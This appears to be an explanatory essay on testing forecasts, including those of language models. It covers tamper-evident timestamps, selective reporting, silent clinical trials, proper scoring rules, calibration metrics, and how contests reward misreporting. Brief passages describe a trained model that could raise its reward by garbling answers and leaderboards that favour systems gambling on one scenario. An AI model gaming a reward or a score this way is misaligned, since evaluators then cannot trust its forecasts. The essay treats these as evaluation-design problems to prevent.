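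Gracia reported the delays openly, and they are easy to avoid by waiting for the block before starting. A delay of a few minutes doesn't matter for a forecast about next spring, but it could invalidate one made just before kick-off. Bitcoin's rules also allow errors of an hour or more in the time written on a block, so OpenTimestamps can't establish the order of events minutes apart. A forecaster who is short of time should use a timestamp authority as well.

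A third option is a public repository, such as a project on GitHub, where anyone can see a file and its history. The date on each saved version, or commit, comes from the author's own computer, and the author can set it to any value. The time the file became public is more useful evidence, but establishing it depends on the hosting company's records or someone else's copy. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) treats a commit date as an "immutable mark", which overstates its reliability. The researchers had also written a program to block publication of any result that lacked an earlier registration, but they found no evidence that anyone had ever connected it.

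A private repository proves even less. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that turns questions into database queries. They wrote down their success criteria and predictions beforehand and stored them, with hashes, in a private repository. For the first main test, however, the registration and the results entered the repository together, at 21:45 on 20 October 2026. The same happened with their predictions for a set of other models. For one later experiment, the gap between registration and result was three minutes, according to a clock the researchers controlled.

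There is some evidence that Memon and colleagues were honest. In the first test, the system cut costs by 29.9%, just short of the registered target of 30%. Someone who wrote the target after seeing the result would be unlikely to choose one that the system had missed. But readers shouldn't have to infer honesty from the results, and the researchers say they will use an external registry in future.

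Even a perfect timestamp doesn't prove that the forecaster didn't know the outcome. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) reports a test whose rules the researchers froze and hashed on their own machines on 13 October 2026, before they had fitted any forecasting model. All five price spikes in the test period had already happened and the prices were public, so the test was a backtest and would have been one even with an outside timestamp. The researchers state that neither the first author nor the software had looked at those prices, which may well be true but can't be confirmed from the hash.

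A similar problem arises when people settle the rules gradually. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) follows a prediction made in an online community of AI agents. The final rule for judging it was in place 3.4 days before the judgment, but the community had settled some of the definitions after seeing part of the data. The data may therefore have shaped the rule, even though the timestamp on the final version is accurate.

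A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, and a tester can use public random numbers to show that something did not exist before a certain time. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, sealed the plan for an experiment with both a timestamp authority and OpenTimestamps, then randomly assigned the experiment's conditions using a later output of a public random-number service run by NIST, the US standards institute. Nobody could have fitted the plan to the assignment, because the assignment did not exist when the plan was sealed. An organiser of forecasts could choose questions the same way, by publishing 1,000 candidates and using a future random number to select the 300 that will be scored.

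Panossian also left three sentences in the sealed plan unchanged after later events made them false, and put the corrections beside them. This is the right way to treat a hashed record, because correcting even a typo would stop the record from matching its hash.

### What a hash cannot prevent

A log can protect its entries from deletion as well as from editing. *Hard to Fool* (2026) describes one in which every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so removing or reordering entries breaks the chain. The owner could still rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards, unless outsiders have a copy of the latest hash. Publishing that hash once a day would be enough to prevent this. But the chain can't reveal forecasts that were never logged or a second log that the owner keeps in reserve.

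In Foresight Arena, for example, anyone can enter with a blockchain address, and each address can make one commitment per round. One person can open as many addresses as they like and report only the best one, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov claim that the design gives agents a record that nobody can report selectively. Seven yes-or-no questions have 128 possible sets of answers, so a person with 128 addresses could enter every set with complete certainty. One address would finish the round with a perfect Brier score of 0, and every hash would match its forecast.

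The trick soon becomes impractical, because two rounds need 16,384 addresses, but a milder version works for longer. In the simulation by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, an agent's average edge over the market after 50 rounds had a standard error of about 0.0036. If someone entered twenty agents with no real edge and independent errors, the best of them would, on average, appear to beat the market by about 0.007, which is more than the 0.0049 edge of the best model in the simulation.

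Hashes also can't detect a silent change of model. Schröder and colleagues followed good practice by recording each model's general name and dated version, such as the GPT-5.5 of 23 April 2026. But readers still have to trust the provider to report the version correctly and the tester to copy it correctly. In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) proposed that providers digitally sign their systems' predictions so that they could be held to account for unfair treatment. A signature would be just as useful on a forecast. It would prove that the forecast came from the provider, but not that the provider had left the model unchanged.

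The organiser can also cheat by dropping questions. If they annul three questions on which a favoured system did badly, all the remaining hashes still match. Foresight Arena averages only over the questions that have resolved by the time of scoring, which is reasonable, but readers need to know how many questions were left out.

### Rules to announce beforehand

The main remedy for selective reporting is to publish in advance the fixed list of questions, the systems being tested and the times at which each system will forecast. Readers can then count the forecasts and see whether any are missing. In the World Cup test, every model should have 1,248 entries, twelve for each of the 104 matches. The organiser should also report how many questions were listed, how many were scored or annulled, and how many are still open.

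The tester also needs a rule for missing forecasts. It could use the system's last valid forecast or, if there is none, 50%, the same value used for a refusal. An unrevealed commitment needs a harsher rule. Suppose a forecaster committed to 90% and the event didn't happen, for a Brier score of 0.81. If unrevealed forecasts counted as 50%, the forecaster could improve that score to 0.25 by not revealing the forecast. Giving every unrevealed commitment the worst score, 1, removes that incentive. It would also punish an honest forecaster who loses the salt, so forecasters should leave a sealed copy with someone they trust.

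Updates should be new entries that never overwrite old ones, and the rules should state which entry counts. Schröder and colleagues made the 24-hour forecast their main one. Otherwise, they could have searched the twelve versions of every forecast for whichever made a model look best. Their comparison with bookmakers shows the danger of such selection, because it uses only the 2-hour forecasts made with search and one of the two prompts. The best of the seven models scored 0.497 against the bookmakers' 0.498. Such a small lead for the best of seven models is no evidence that the model is better than the bookmakers.

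Finally, each system should have one named entry, tied to a person or company and not just an address. Developers who want to test five versions can enter all five, as long as they name them beforehand and report all the scores. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which researchers register their plan before the model they will use has been released. The plan fixes the prompts, the settings, the rules for reading and excluding answers, and the rule for choosing the model. Because the model isn't out yet, researchers can't have tried several versions of the plan on it and kept the best.

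### Who may see the forecasts

Forecasters can usually publish an election forecast immediately. In a contest, rivals shouldn't see one another's forecasts before the deadline, and whoever resolves the questions shouldn't see any forecasts until the outcomes are settled. The hardest case is a forecast whose readers can affect the outcome. Hospitals handle this with silent trials, in which a model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them don't see the predictions.

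In the first six months of 2024, Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, tested a model that predicted, at admission, how long each heart patient would stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the test covered 1,052 admissions. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. A doctor who saw a prediction of ten days might have planned to discharge the patient on day ten, and the model would have looked accurate partly because the doctor had acted on the prediction.

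Secrecy also protects patients from a bad model. *The silent trial* describes a test of a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random infant with an obstruction above a random infant without one, was 0.90 in development. In the silent trial it was 0.50, so clinicians using that version would have been acting on predictions no better than chance. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed since development. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of silent-trial data.

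*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model at a hospital in Amsterdam that estimates each cardiology outpatient's chance of an unplanned admission or death within two years, so the hospital must wait up to two years to score it. Researchers can open the estimates in the patients' electronic records, but nobody is supposed to use them for treatment. A researcher at a university hospital may also treat patients, so the log should record who opened each estimate and when.

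There is no standard procedure for keeping forecasts from being changed or selected later. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines a silent trial as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patient care. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found huge variation in how hospitals run these trials. When a model is said to have passed one, it is therefore worth asking who could see its predictions.

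They should also ask who decided when to end the trial. If a model works, each extra month of a silent trial keeps useful warnings from doctors, so the clinical team has a good reason to stop early. But a team that checks the results each month and stops after a good month is also selecting forecasts, even if it reveals every prediction the model made. The team should fix the length of the trial, or the number of outcomes it will wait for, before the first patient arrives.

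## Choosing a scoring rule

The tester's published plan should also name the formula for scoring the forecasts, because a tester who chose it after seeing the results could sometimes choose the winner. Suppose ten events all happen. A cautious forecaster gave each of them 50%, while a bold one gave 95% to nine of them and 0.01% to the tenth. The bold forecaster has a much better Brier score, 0.10 against 0.25, where lower is better. But the bold forecaster has a worse log score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, because the penalty for the 0.01% forecast outweighs the advantage on the other nine.

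### Proper and improper scores

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov include in their paper, takes two lines. If the true chance is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

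= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty of the event and doesn't depend on the report. The term (p − q)² is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected score. If the forecaster doesn't know the true chance, the same argument holds with q as the forecaster's believed probability.

Scoring forecasts by absolute error, the distance between the probability and the outcome, rewards exaggeration. If the true chance is 0.9, the honest report has an expected error of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, while a report of 1.0 has an expected error of only 0.10. Without the square, the expected error is a straight line in the reported probability, so the best report is always at one end, and a forecaster who believes 51% does best by reporting 100%.

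The choice of scoring rule matters even though a language model may have no motive to exaggerate, because its developer uses scores to choose between versions. A version that rounds every forecast to 0% or 100% will tend to have a lower absolute error, so a developer who chooses by that measure will tend to release an overconfident system even if no one is dishonest. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) accordingly recommends strictly proper rules even where no person is involved, as in setting a model's parameters.

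### The general form

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave a rigorous version of a result by the statistician Leonard Savage that covers practically all of them. For a yes-or-no event, take any curve G(p) that bends upwards everywhere, with slope G′(p), and give the forecaster these rewards:

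G(p) + (1 − p) × G′(p) if the event happens

G(p) − p × G′(p) if it does not

If the true chance is q, the expected reward is G(p) + (q − p) × G′(p). This is the height at q of the tangent to the curve G at p. A curve that bends upwards lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the expected reward is highest when p equals q. Choosing G(p) = p² − p gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and other curves give other rules.

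| Rule | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | −(1 − p)² | −p² |
| Log | ln p | ln(1 − p) |
| Spherical | p / √(p² + (1 − p)²) | (1 − p) / √(p² + (1 − p)²) |

Higher scores are better in this table, as in Gneiting and Raftery's paper. Recent papers mostly use the opposite convention, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), so it is worth checking the sign before comparing results.

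The beta family of scoring rules lets the tester decide which probabilities matter most. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 can stand for someone who acts only if the probability is higher than t. The rule gives each threshold a weight w(t), proportional to t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1). If the event happens, the loss is the integral of (1 − t) × w(t) over the thresholds above the forecast. If it doesn't, the loss is the integral of t × w(t) over the thresholds below it. With α = β = 1, all thresholds count equally and the loss is half the Brier score. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low probabilities, with a peak at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) gives most weight to those near 50%.

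Strict propriety guarantees only that an honest forecast has the best expected score, and its advantage over other forecasts may be tiny. Under the Beta(8,8) scoring rule, forecasts of 1% and 10% score within 0.0001 of each other whatever the outcome, on a scale where the worst loss is 0.5.

### Brier or log

The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident errors. Suppose the true chance is 90% and the forecaster says 99%. The expected Brier score rises 9%, from 0.090 to 0.098. The expected log loss (the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better) rises 44%, from 0.325 to 0.470.

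The contrast is greater for rare events. Suppose a dangerous fault has a 1% chance of occurring and a system forecasts 0.01%, understating the risk a hundredfold. Compared with a correct forecast, its expected Brier score rises only from 0.0099 to 0.0100, but its expected log loss rises from 0.056 to 0.092.

This can affect a ranking. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin flips and half are about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips, for an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves its score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, for a clearly better average of about 0.10. Their log losses would be nearly equal, at 0.347 and 0.338, if the second forecaster is equally confident about every coin flip.

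The log score is better when the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters and the tester trusts the recorded outcomes. The Brier score is better when some outcomes may be wrong, or when a single extreme forecast shouldn't decide the comparison. If a resolver mistakenly records Yes for an event that a system gave a 0.01% chance, the log loss on that question is 9.2, which adds 0.03 to the average over 300 questions. The same mistake adds 0.003 to the average Brier score. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, along with calibration. The tester should still state in the plan which score is the main result.

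A forecast of exactly 0% for an event that happens has an infinite log loss, so one such answer would put a forecaster last however good their other forecasts were. Testers usually prevent this by clipping forecasts, for example by treating those below 0.1% as 0.1% and those above 99.9% as 99.9%. The worst possible loss is then 6.9. The clipped rule is still proper, but not strictly, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.01% gets the same score for saying 0.01%, 0.1% or 0%. The lower limit should therefore be below the smallest probability that matters in the test.

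Capping the loss instead of the forecast is a mistake because it can reward false certainty. With a cap of 5 per question, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 1% chance expects a loss of 0.056 from forecasting 1%, but only 0.050 from forecasting 0%. Levy used such a cap in training, but it did not cause this problem in the main experiment, where the reward compared each forecast with a market price rather than a single outcome.

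### Forecasts of quantities

Many forecasts are about a number, such as a temperature or a growth rate. The ranked probability score evaluates such a forecast at several thresholds, because a yes-or-no question about a single threshold would ignore most of it. The tester divides the possible results into ordered ranges and, at each boundary between ranges, takes the forecast probability that the result will fall below it. The score is the sum of the Brier scores for these probabilities, so lower is better.

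For example, suppose there are five temperature ranges, from very cold to very warm, and the week turns out very warm. One forecaster gave 60% to "warm", another gave 60% to "very cold", and both gave 10% to each of their other four ranges. Both gave 10% to what happened, so they have the same log score. They also have the same Brier score if it is the sum of the squared errors for the five ranges. The ranked probability score is 0.95 for the forecaster who expected a warm week and 2.30 for the one who expected a very cold week. Giving 20% to every range would have scored 1.20.

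The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses this approach in a live contest, the AI Weather Quest. Every week, teams forecast temperature, pressure and rainfall roughly three to four weeks ahead, giving a probability to each of five ranges that were equally common in past years. The organisers report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the team's ranked probability score to that of a reference forecast based on past weather. The forecaster who expected a warm week would have a skill score of 1 − 0.95/1.20 = 0.21.

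Skill scores are easy to read, since 0 means no better than the reference and 1 means perfect, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper. The problem comes from dividing by the reference's score, which also depends on the outcome. Suppose a tester calculates a Brier skill score for each question separately, with a reference forecast of 10%. The reference scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the same squared error counts 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% would do best by reporting 0.5%. Averaging both scores over many questions before dividing makes the distortion negligible. Subtracting the reference's score instead of dividing by it, as the edge does, avoids the distortion completely.

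The continuous ranked probability score extends the idea to every possible threshold. If F(y) is the forecast probability that the result will be y or less, and the result is x, the score is:

∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

Here 1{y ≥ x} is 1 if y is at least x and 0 otherwise. The score has the same unit as the quantity, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error. Suppose one system forecasts 20°C, while another gives a bell curve centred on 20°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. If the temperature turns out to be 20°C, they score 0 and 0.47. If it is 24°C, they score 4 and 2.9. The tester can therefore compare a system that states its uncertainty with one that doesn't.

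The log score also works for quantities, using the height of the forecast curve at the actual result. It gives no credit for probability placed close to the result but not at it. Many atmospheric scientists consider this a defect, but Bernardo, whom Gneiting and Raftery cite, argued in 1979 that only the probability immediately around the true value should count. The log score can also be exploited when results are rounded. Official growth figures come in steps of 0.1%, so a forecaster could improve the score without limit by drawing ever narrower spikes at 0.5%, 0.6% and 0.7%. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting challenge. The continuous ranked probability score doesn't reward such spikes.

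### Training one model under five rules

All strictly proper rules have the same best answer. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether training on different rules also produces the same forecaster. They trained a separate copy of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B under each of five rules, using the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from news between July 2024 and January 2026.

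For each question, the model read summaries of earlier news and wrote eight answers. The rule scored each answer against the outcome, and training made the answers that scored better than the average of the eight more likely. The usual version of this method also divides the scores by their spread within the group. Turtel and colleagues left out the division because it changes the size of the rewards and so interferes with the rule's incentives. Levy had kept it, and added a note in October 2026 saying that keeping it weakened the thesis's results from training on outcomes.

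Turtel and colleagues also clipped forecasts at 0.1% and 99.9%, and under the log rule they gave unreadable answers a penalty of 8, which is larger than the penalty for the worst readable answer. Otherwise the model could have improved its reward by garbling an answer that was likely to be wrong.

They then tested each copy on 965 other questions, with five answers per question. The calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the AUC measures how well the forecasts rank events that happened above events that didn't.

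| Training rule | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

About 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes, so forecasting 28.5% for every one would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Training improved the Brier score under every rule, by 0.013 to 0.021. The choice of rule mattered less, since four of the five trained copies scored within about 0.003 of one another.

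The copies trained on the Brier score and the log score each did best on the rule they were trained on. Most of these results come from a single training run, so they are weak evidence that developers should train on the rule used to grade their models. When Turtel and colleagues ran the log and Brier versions three times each, the log-trained copies had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three Brier-trained copies ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread about nine times the gap between the two rules in the table.

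The log rule's advantage in calibration held up better, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, although one of its three runs had an error of 0.063. Beta(8,8) did worst on most measures, which is consistent with its giving nearly the same score to forecasts of 1% and 10%, but it had only one run. The copies also used different amounts of computing. The one trained under Beta(8,8) wrote about 2,700 tokens (word fragments) per answer, compared with about 360 for the one trained under the spherical rule.

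Turtel and colleagues found a more stable difference in the kind of error. They estimated that the Brier-trained copies used more relevant information and the log-trained copies varied less at random in all three runs. Averaging several answers cancels some of the random variation, so the Brier rule may suit a system that averages, and the log rule may suit one that acts on a single answer. The experiment covered one model and one set of questions, so this is a hypothesis to test on other systems.

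### Accuracy, averages and profit

Papers often report accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast was on the right side of 50%. Accuracy is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score. It is also nearly useless for rare events. If 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who gives 0% to all of them is 95% accurate, and so is one who gives 40% to those that happen and 1% to the rest. Paleka and colleagues would use accuracy only as a sanity check.

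Averaging the scores from a proper rule can also create a bad incentive when forecasters choose their questions, because they can improve their average by skipping hard ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should, to protect that average, skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even when they know that probability exactly.

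A subtler problem arises when forecasters can update their forecasts daily and the tester averages the score over the days a question was open. Sempere and Lawsen found this on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. If the event happens, the forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, the same forecast counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. The forecaster therefore minimises:

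0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74%. The solution is to divide by the number of days the question was scheduled to stay open, so that a question that resolves early counts for less. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem and that its professional superforecasters used a platform with a proper scoring rule.

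Trading profit is a popular measure because it is hard to make money from a market without knowing something. But profit also depends on timing, fees and the size of the bets. A trader who correctly gives an event a 60% chance when the price is 50 cents has an advantage, but will almost certainly go broke by staking everything on each of ten such bets. Someone with no advantage can still make a profit by buying shares at 97 cents in events that have a 97% chance. Of traders who make 20 independent bets of this kind, 54% will win every time and show a profit before fees.

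Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a test in which six leading models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. Such a large gap between platforms suggests the results reflect more than the models' forecasting ability.

Fixing the size of the bets in advance removes much of the problem. Suppose the system always divides its money between Yes and No in proportion to its forecast. With a forecast of 60% and a price of 50 cents, its money grows by 20% if the event happens and shrinks by 20% if it doesn't. Ignoring fees and the effect of its own bets on the price, the logarithm of the factor by which its money changes equals its log score minus the market's, so profit measured this way is a proper score. Profit under the system's own betting strategy is the right measure for someone who wants to trade with the system,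 but it depends on the strategy as well as the forecasts.

### Prizes for first place

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score. A forecaster who wants to come first may do better by misreporting. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event. Ann believes the event is 80% likely, and her rival reports 90%. If Ann reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

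Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, said he modelled the other entries as well as the games, then searched for the forecasts most likely to win a prize.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated how much such tactics help. In a contest with five questions about quantities and 30 other players, a forecaster who knew the true distributions and reported them finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected from luck alone. Misreporting two of the five distributions raised the figure to 17.3%. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions and a reward for the top five, the most successful group was skilled forecasters who changed their forecast closest to 50% to 0% or 100% at random. Honest skilled forecasters did worse than unskilled ones, whose large errors sometimes turned out to be lucky.

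Betting on one uncertainty that many questions share is even more effective. In September 2024, many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A gambler could assume one winner and answer every question accordingly, instead of averaging over both possible winners as an honest forecaster had to.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether all the coins in a contest land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. The honest forecast for each flip is 50%, which has a log loss of 0.69. A gambler who always says two thirds has an expected loss of 0.64 if the guess about the hidden coin is right and 0.87 if it is wrong. The average is 0.75, which is worse than the honest forecaster's 0.69. But if a second gambler always says one third, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly beat the honest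 forecaster in a long contest, whichever way the hidden coin lands.

This can happen without any AI system gambling deliberately. If a leaderboard contains many systems with different biases, some will be biased toward the way the shared uncertainty resolves, and the winner is likely to be one of them. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models commit to one scenario this consistently.

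### Repairing the incentives

The simplest fix is to pay every forecaster according to their score. Organisers often prefer one big prize because it attracts more attention and requires only one payment. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no single-prize contest can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. They propose awarding the prize by a lottery in which better scores give better odds of winning.

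With two forecasters, the one with the better Brier score has a chance of winning equal to one half plus half the difference between their scores. In the earlier example, Ann would expect a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reported 80%, and 49.4% if she reported 95%. Honest reporting improves her chance, but the draw is close to a coin toss, so the worse forecaster will often win.

For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose running one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%. However, honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if learning one event's result wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Questions that all depend on the same election don't meet this condition.

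Adding questions has the same limitation. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, the benefit of distorting a single answer was much smaller once a contest had about ten questions, but those questions were independent. If a thousand questions were all about the consequences of one election, a system that gambled on the winner and guessed right would still be rewarded. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing systems over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each. The result of any one election is then unknown in only one of them, and a system that gambles is unlikely to guess right in every period.

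The gaming may do less harm than it seems to. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of gamed forecasts was more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Exaggeration can offset the tendency of simple averages to stay too close to 50%. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts already correct for this tendency and can take advantage of honest reports. The argument also doesn't help someone who wants to know how well a particular system forecasts.

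Even a fair lottery may fail if entrants value the title of winner more than the prize money. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, which would remove that reward, but an AI company has little reason to enter a contest if it can't advertise winning.

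## Measuring calibration

An average score can rank two forecasters, but it doesn't show why one is worse. The worse forecaster may be overconfident, which is a calibration error and often easy to correct. Or it may be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which only better information or better reasoning will improve.

Suppose a forecaster answers twenty questions, giving 20% to ten events and 80% to the other ten. Three of the events at 20% happen, and so do seven of those at 80%. A reliability table sets the forecasts beside the frequencies:

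| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 10 points |
| 80% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots the same figures, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the frequency on the vertical axis. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the point for 20% is above the diagonal and the point for 80% is below it, which indicates overconfidence.

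The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group counting in proportion to its number of forecasts:

(10/20) × 0.10 + (10/20) × 0.10 = 0.10

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score of these twenty forecasts is 0.22. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that splits such a score into three parts. Let group k contain nₖ forecasts of pₖ, let oₖ be the frequency of events in that group, and let ō be the frequency over all N questions:

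Brier score = ō(1 − ō) + (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)²

The first term is the uncertainty of the questions. Half of the twenty events happened, so it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the score for saying 50% every time. The second is miscalibration, here 0.1² = 0.01. The third is discrimination, which measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the overall frequency. It is 0.2² = 0.04, and is subtracted because discrimination improves the score. The total is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.22. Many papers call the third term "resolution", which is unrelated to resolving a question.

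Overconfidence therefore added only 0.01 to this forecaster's score. Saying 30% and 70% would have scored 0.21, and to improve further, the forecaster would have had to better separate the events that happened from those that didn't. The uncertainty term is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so a forecaster's edge over a market is its advantage in discrimination plus its advantage in calibration, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show.

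Miscalibration can worsen a score much more than this. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, examined 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, from the summer of 2016. The ECMWF's forecasting system, which they describe as world-leading, scored 0.266. Forecasting the overall frequency of rain every day would have scored a better 0.244. The system separated wet days from dry ones better than a forecast based on past weather, with a discrimination of 0.044 compared with 0.032, but its miscalibration was 0.066, which exceeded its discrimination.

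### Small samples and the choice of groups

Twenty forecasts are too few to show that a forecaster is overconfident. If ten events each have a 20% chance, three or more of them will happen about 32% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the same twenty forecasts would have an average calibration error of 0.097, and would have an error of 0.10 or more over 60% of the time. Chance deviations don't cancel out, because the measure counts a gap in either direction as an error. Interpreting a calibration error therefore requires knowing the number of forecasts. With 2,000 such forecasts, this forecaster's average error would fall to about 0.01, and an error of 0.10 would be strong evidence of miscalibration.

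Real forecasters also use more than two probabilities, so testers sort the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width. The choice of bins can greatly change the result. If a tester put all twenty forecasts into one bin, the average forecast and the frequency would both be 50%, and the calibration error would be 0. If the forecaster had instead said 20.1%, 20.2% and so on, and the tester grouped only identical forecasts, each group would hold one event. Its frequency would be 0% or 100%, and the calibration error across all the groups would be about 0.38. Even a small change in the number of bins can matter. Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different diagrams for one set of rain forecasts from Niamey when they used 9, 10 and 11 bins.

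Isotonic regression sets the bins from the data, assuming only that the chance of an event never falls as the forecast rises. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each distinct forecast as its own group. Whenever the event was more frequent in one group than in the next one up, it merges the two, and it continues until the frequencies never fall. In the ECMWF's forecasts, one resulting group covered forecasts between 17% and 38%, and rain fell on 12.5% of those days. Another covered forecasts between 40% and 81%, and rain fell on 48.1% of those days.

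In the twenty-forecast example, this method leaves the two groups unchanged and splits the Brier score the same way as Murphy's formula. It is better when the forecasts take many values, because Murphy's formula is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are identical.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also add a band around the diagonal to show how much of a gap could be luck. A program simulates the outcomes many times as if every forecast were correct, then marks the range that contains 90% of the simulated frequencies at each forecast. A curve that leaves the band is evidence of miscalibration. But the simulation treats the questions as independent, so the band will be too narrow if many of them depend on the same election.

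*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) measures calibration without bins. For each probability, it averages the errors of all the forecasts nearby, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It then averages the size of these local errors. A fixed rule sets the width of the neighbourhood, so the tester has nothing to adjust. For the twenty forecasts the result is about 0.10, and it hardly changes if they become 20.1%, 20.2% and so on. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists two other measures with nearly the same name, one of which uses a fixed width of 0.01, so a tester should state which version they used.

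### Why good calibration is weak evidence of skill

Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Foster and Hart (2023) use this example to show that both can be perfectly calibrated, although their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25.

A forecaster who knows more can have a higher calibration error. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals and a separate question on whether each will become pope. The first forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. One of the 100 becomes pope, so the calibration error is exactly 0. The second gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the front-runners wins, so the actual rate is 20% among the five and 0% among the rest, which gives this forecaster a calibration error of about 0.01.

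The second forecast was more useful, and it gets better proper scores, with a Brier score of 0.0085 against 0.0099 and a log loss of 0.032 against 0.056. Its apparent miscalibration may also be due to chance, since all hundred questions depend on the same election. If one of the five front-runners won in about half of all such elections, this forecaster would be almost perfectly calibrated in the long run.

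A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the events. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster that randomises can bring its probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the outcomes. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected the paper without review, saying the result could not be true, and it took seven years to be published.

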